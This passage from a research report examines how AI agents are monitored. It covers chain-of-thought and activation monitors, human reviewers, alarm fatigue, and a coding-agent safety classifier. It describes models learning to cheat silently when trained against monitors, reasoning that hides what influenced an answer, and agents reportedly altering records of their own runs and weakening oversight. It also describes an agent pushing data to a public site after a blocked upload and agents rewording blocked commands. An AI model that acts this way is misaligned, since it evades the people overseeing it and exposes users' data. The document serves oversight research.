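Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it favours silent cheating over both open cheating and honest work. A larger penalty would make open cheating earn less than honest work but wouldn't change the reward for silent cheating. The monitor would raise fewer alarms with either penalty, because training selects for behaviour it doesn't catch.

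Researchers knew about this risk before Google's accident. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor that could read the chain of thought caught cheating far better than one given only actions and outputs. They also warned that training against such a monitor could lead a model to keep cheating while hiding its intentions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice".

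The same problem can affect activation monitors. If a probe's score lowers the reward, training can change the activations that the probe reads without changing the behaviour. A developer can still use a monitor's alarms to find and repair tasks that reward cheating, as Goodfire suggests, because the repairs make cheating less rewarding whether or not the model mentions it.

Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor and no labels of good and bad behaviour, so it gives the model no direct reason to avoid a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with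 undamaged reasoning, it also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

This is a promising result, but reasoning can predict an action without explaining it. Before action 14, the line "the server can't reach the file, so upload it" predicts the upload but doesn't mention the data rule. The researchers also deliberately damaged the models' reasoning, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well on a model like Astra, which may not need to write out its reasoning.

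### Reasoning can be necessary and still leave things out

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that written reasoning may be necessary for a model's answer without being necessary for the particular thing a monitor is looking for. Monitoring can therefore fail even if, as some argue, a model can't hide reasoning it has to write down to reach an answer. The paper distinguishes four levels of necessity, using the example of a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor checks whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

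- **Level 0.** The model may not need written reasoning at all. If the case is easy, the text may only justify a diagnosis the model had already reached.
- **Level 1.** The model needs written reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but perhaps not to take age into account. It might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units step by step, and then factor in the patient's age all at once.
- **Level 2.** The model can't take age into account separately from the written reasoning. For example, age might slightly bias many of the steps it needs to reach the diagnosis.
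- **Level 3.m.** The model has to devote at least m consecutive tokens mainly to the patient's age.

To measure how often a detail matters, the researchers compare answers with and without it. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 60% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 45% when it doesn't. Then sex must have influenced at least

(60% − 45%) / 60% = 25%

of the correct answers. If only 5% of those answers come with reasoning that mentions the influence, the monitorability score is 5% / 25% = 0.2. A score of 1 means that the reasoning mentions the influence at least as often as this minimum requires. For level 1, the researchers count only cases in which the model has less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without written reasoning.

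On a difficult set of thyroid cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2 across four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They expect reasoning to become monitorable at level 3.m if m is large enough, but they haven't tested this. Even then, a model could write unrelated words while doing the necessary computation.

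The tests used harmless tasks and examined why a model gave an answer, which is often harder to see than what it did. The method also can't show which individual answers a detail influenced. But the levels help explain why written reasoning can work so well as a signal in one incident and fail in another. The Hugging Face attack required long planning about the attack itself, so it was probably close to level 3.m. In the coding session, the agent needs a lot of reasoning to repair the export, but it could misjudge the data rule in passing, which would be level 1 or 2.

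### One depth or several

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended in 2025 that developers monitor written reasoning alongside other safety methods and consider how their decisions might affect its readability. The paper explains that this reasoning can be revealing because the usual form of reinforcement learning rewards the final answer without directly judging the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Google's accident removed this protection, and better pretraining can make the reasoning less necessary. The view that written reasoning is useful but fragile has held up well.

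Monitors would still miss much more sabotage if they stopped reading agents' reasoning now. The outside test of Astra included a task where the model had to detect sabotage in recorded sessions without writing any reasoning of its own. With false alarms limited to 1.5%, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it saw the agent's reasoning and actions, but only 54% from the actions alone. GPT-5.5 had almost the same results (99% and 56%), so a more capable monitor didn't make up for the missing reasoning. The gap would be smaller for agents that wrote less about what they were doing.

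Activations are an obvious signal to add, and Anthropic's interpretability team has made detecting unspoken misalignment a priority. But models have also shown some control over their activations, so monitoring them doesn't avoid these problems. The activation probes described earlier have other weaknesses, such as losing recall after a model is fine-tuned.

Monitoring at several depths makes sense because the same change may not affect them all equally. A model may decide on the upload without writing anything, but it still has to send the file. Conversely, OpenAI reported that Astra agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, while their reasoning remained transparent. A company that relied only on the action records could have missed this.

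The company shouldn't assume that the signals fail independently, though, because more capable models seem to be getting better at avoiding both kinds of monitor. Combined recall could therefore fall faster than either monitor's results suggest.

A company can check whether the signals stay readable by testing each new model on the same planted cases with actions alone, with reasoning added, and with activations added if available. If adding the reasoning catches fewer extra cases than before, the company may need to block more actions before they run instead of waiting for the agent to reveal its purpose. Customers without access to a model's reasoning or activations can't run the full comparison and depend on what the developer publishes. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for monitorability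 reports into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

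## Studies of people who handle alarms

Even when a signal stays readable, a person often has to decide what to do about it. That person also has a recall and a false alarm rate, which depend on how many alarms arrive, how many are real and what information comes with them.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the people who oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a reviewer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones) from the criterion (how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling a case harmful). In the simplest version, each case leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of harmless cases form one bell curve, and those of harmful cases form another, higher up the scale. The reviewer calls a case harmful if the impression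 passes a personal threshold.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If H is the reviewer's recall and F the reviewer's false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 16% becomes −1 and 2.3% becomes −2. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves. The criterion c is 0 when the threshold lies halfway between them and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to call anything harmful. Three invented reviewers show the difference:

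| | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer C | 84% | 2.3% | 3 | 0.5 |

A and B are equally good at telling cases apart, but B wants more evidence before flagging one. A manager who told B to be more suspicious would get A's results, including the extra false alarms. To get C's results, B would need better information, more time or more skill.

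A high criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. If correct decisions cost nothing, a reviewer should call a case harmful when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful case as from a harmless one, where

β = (odds that a case is harmless) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

For the bell curves above, the best criterion is c = ln β / d′. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 reads random sessions from the earlier base-rate example, where one in 10,000 is harmful. The best c is about 2.3, at which the reviewer catches only 10% of the harmful sessions. If the same reviewer reads only the sessions that the monitor flagged, about one in 112 is harmful. The best c is then close to 0, and the reviewer catches 83% of the harmful sessions in that group. The 83% figure is somewhat optimistic, because harmless sessions that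 look suspicious to a monitor may also look suspicious to a person.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, because they receive too many. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* cites estimates that a nurse responds to 150 to 400 alarms per patient in a shift and spends 35% of their working time doing so. Only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to clinical action.

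Estimates of how many alarms are false vary widely. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a range of 80% to 99% for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed only 15.3% as false. Much of the difference probably comes from how "false" is defined. If a patient's oxygen level drops and recovers within seconds, the alarm is correct but requires no action. A company monitoring AI systems could similarly underestimate how much of its reviewers' time is wasted if it counts only factually wrong alarms as false.

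Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals for *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*. The median time before staff confirmed an alarm was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for minor ones. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to severe alarms by one second, but fewer than five to do the same for minor alarms. Busy hours differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the extra alarms may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that people can keep responding quickly to severe alarms, even when alarms are frequent, if they can immediately tell which ones are severe.

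Many alarms are also very short. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that sounded only after a sustained change would filter out most of these, much as a rolling average smooths out a stray token. But a monitor that waited could miss the upload at action 14 in the coding session, which might take only seconds.

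Making each alarm easier to check can also help. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses with a smartwatch that helped them assess alarms responded to those that needed action in a median of 3.3 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes without it.

These findings apply only partly to AI oversight. A nurse can look at the patient, while someone reviewing an agent may have to reconstruct what happened over hundreds of actions, so each unnecessary alarm can waste much more time. Response times also don't show whether fatigue lowers sensitivity or raises the criterion. But the general finding that people stop responding to alarms that rarely need action probably does apply, since users of coding agents behave similarly.

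### Why people miss rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to say they had found one (their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations), but they could still tell targets from other objects about as well (their sensitivity didn't change reliably). Professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable difference from novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, which can be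 a sign of publication bias.

The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since this kept reminding them how rare targets were. People who review AI agents seldom get such quick feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. The opposite problem can also occur. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people who received no feedback began to include milder examples in a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a serious violation might similarly start to report trivial ones.

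The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Companies can therefore use planted attacks to measure how many cases reviewers miss, but shouldn't count on them to make reviewers more alert.

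Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention, which suggests giving reviewers shorter shifts. Another option is to use a cascade that sends reviewers fewer harmless cases. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion for reporting a target shifted more when target frequency differed more, so raising the share of real alarms should make reviewers less reluctant to call a case harmful.

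Searching an image for a few seconds is very different from reading an agent's trace, and few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%. The exact miss rates are therefore unlikely to apply to trace review, but the shift in criterion probably will, because it appeared across many kinds of search.

### Relying on automated checks

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated judgement instead of checking the evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar tendency by asking 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

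Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it. More skilled programmers did better, but people who often used AI agents did not.

A visible failure made participants more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately before had a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they give reason to worry about monitors that rarely raise alarms. An engineer may take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the agent's work is safe, even if the monitor was never designed to detect the problem.

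One way to reduce this reliance is to have people judge a case before they see the monitor's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure is then right in

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 82.6%

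of cases. That is better than the person or the AI alone, but 38% of cases need a second person. The procedure therefore suits decisions such as banning an account better than the approval of every command.

### How people approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

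The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are probably safe. But many users also turned permission checks off, much as hospital staff silence alarms. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode without these checks.

People may examine plans more closely than single commands because plans are easier to understand and appear less often. This favours asking people to approve plans rather than individual commands. In the coding session, however, the plan would have listed a repair to the export script but not the upload to a public website, because the agent thought of the upload only after actions 12 and 13 failed. A company that relies on approving plans still needs a way to catch actions that depart from them.

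Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions this way. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so than the others (70% compared with 43%). Heavier use might explain this difference, since heavier users may both hear about more incidents and receive more approval requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The results are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

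Approval requests can also leave out what a person needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. Users had allowed actions automatically in 80 cases, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A person who sees only "python3 setup.py" can't tell what the script will change.

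### What changed when a classifier took over

In auto mode, a classifier rather than the user approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic compared the classifier with people before making it the default. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. Only six testers refused a command that the classifier allowed, so asking a person as well would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

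The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) can't be calculated. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, roughly the share of requests that real users reject, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which would mean they were poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to refuse.

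The classifier's published error rates come from an earlier version. It has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

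The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

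The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Including these made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it read only the commands, it missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Inside the company, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode stopped this action, which was very similar to action 14.

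Auto mode also calls on people after repeated blocks instead of after each one. When an action is blocked, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In a session with 200 harmless actions, a false alarm rate of 0.4% produces an average of 0.8 blocks, so people should rarely be interrupted unnecessarily.

The disadvantage is that an agent may get several chances to do something harmful before anyone is alerted. If the classifier missed 17% of attempts and its errors were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier should often judge similar commands the same way. An agent that rewords a blocked command could still benefit, though.

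Results from real use also favoured auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. In outside tests by Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Another company, Trajectory Labs, found that no planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helped, because only 0.09% succeeded without it.

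Anthropic ran or arranged all these tests of its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough to be strong evidence that its classifier beats a tired user. The evidence that it beats careful reviewers who see few requests is much weaker, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What to show a reviewer

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report the most useful experiment on this question in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 people to approve or refuse an agent's actions. Participants could recognise some of the unsafe actions, like the upload in the coding session, only from earlier steps.

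Each participant used one of four displays. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log. The last contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated the combined consequence. Each display produced 240 decisions, half of them on unsafe actions. Pooling these decisions gives the following d′ and c:

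| What people saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

With more information, people became better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones and also more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. It is less certain that organising them helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence didn't help with violations that depended on several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either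 display.

Half the actions in the experiment were unsafe, so people who rarely see unsafe actions would probably approve a larger share of them. The better displays took about twice as long to read as the short description. Someone with 100 requests a day would need about 55 minutes instead of 27, and might soon stop reading. A detailed display therefore makes most sense after a classifier has removed the routine requests.

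Highlights and summaries can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent had completed web tasks correctly. One display showed the ordinary trace, and the other added highlighted passages, links and a checklist of requirements. Participants judged 35 of 48 results correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the additions. But when they wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the additions.

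The checklist may have contributed to this, because it reflected the agent's own reasoning and showed a green check mark even when the agent mistakenly thought it had met a requirement. The agent's final report could mislead a reviewer of the coding session in a similar way. It would be safer to determine an action's consequence from recorded commands and files, as Hossain and colleagues do, and to link each claim to its evidence.

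Involving people more often has mixed results. In a test with 16 people, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* found that taking part in an agent's decisions revealed errors that a later review would have missed. However, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the method of oversight had more effect on how many problematic actions people saw than on their ability to correct them.

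None of these experiments gave people a probe's score or a written description of a model's activations. With only a score, a reviewer would have to reconstruct the situation, just as with a bare permission request. A written description might suggest what to look for, but false statements in it could increase false confidence, as the check marks may have done. For action 14, a reviewer would probably do best with one sentence saying that the file holds customer records and is about to go to a public site, with links to action 11 and the rule about customer data. The probe's score could determine how soon the reviewer sees it.
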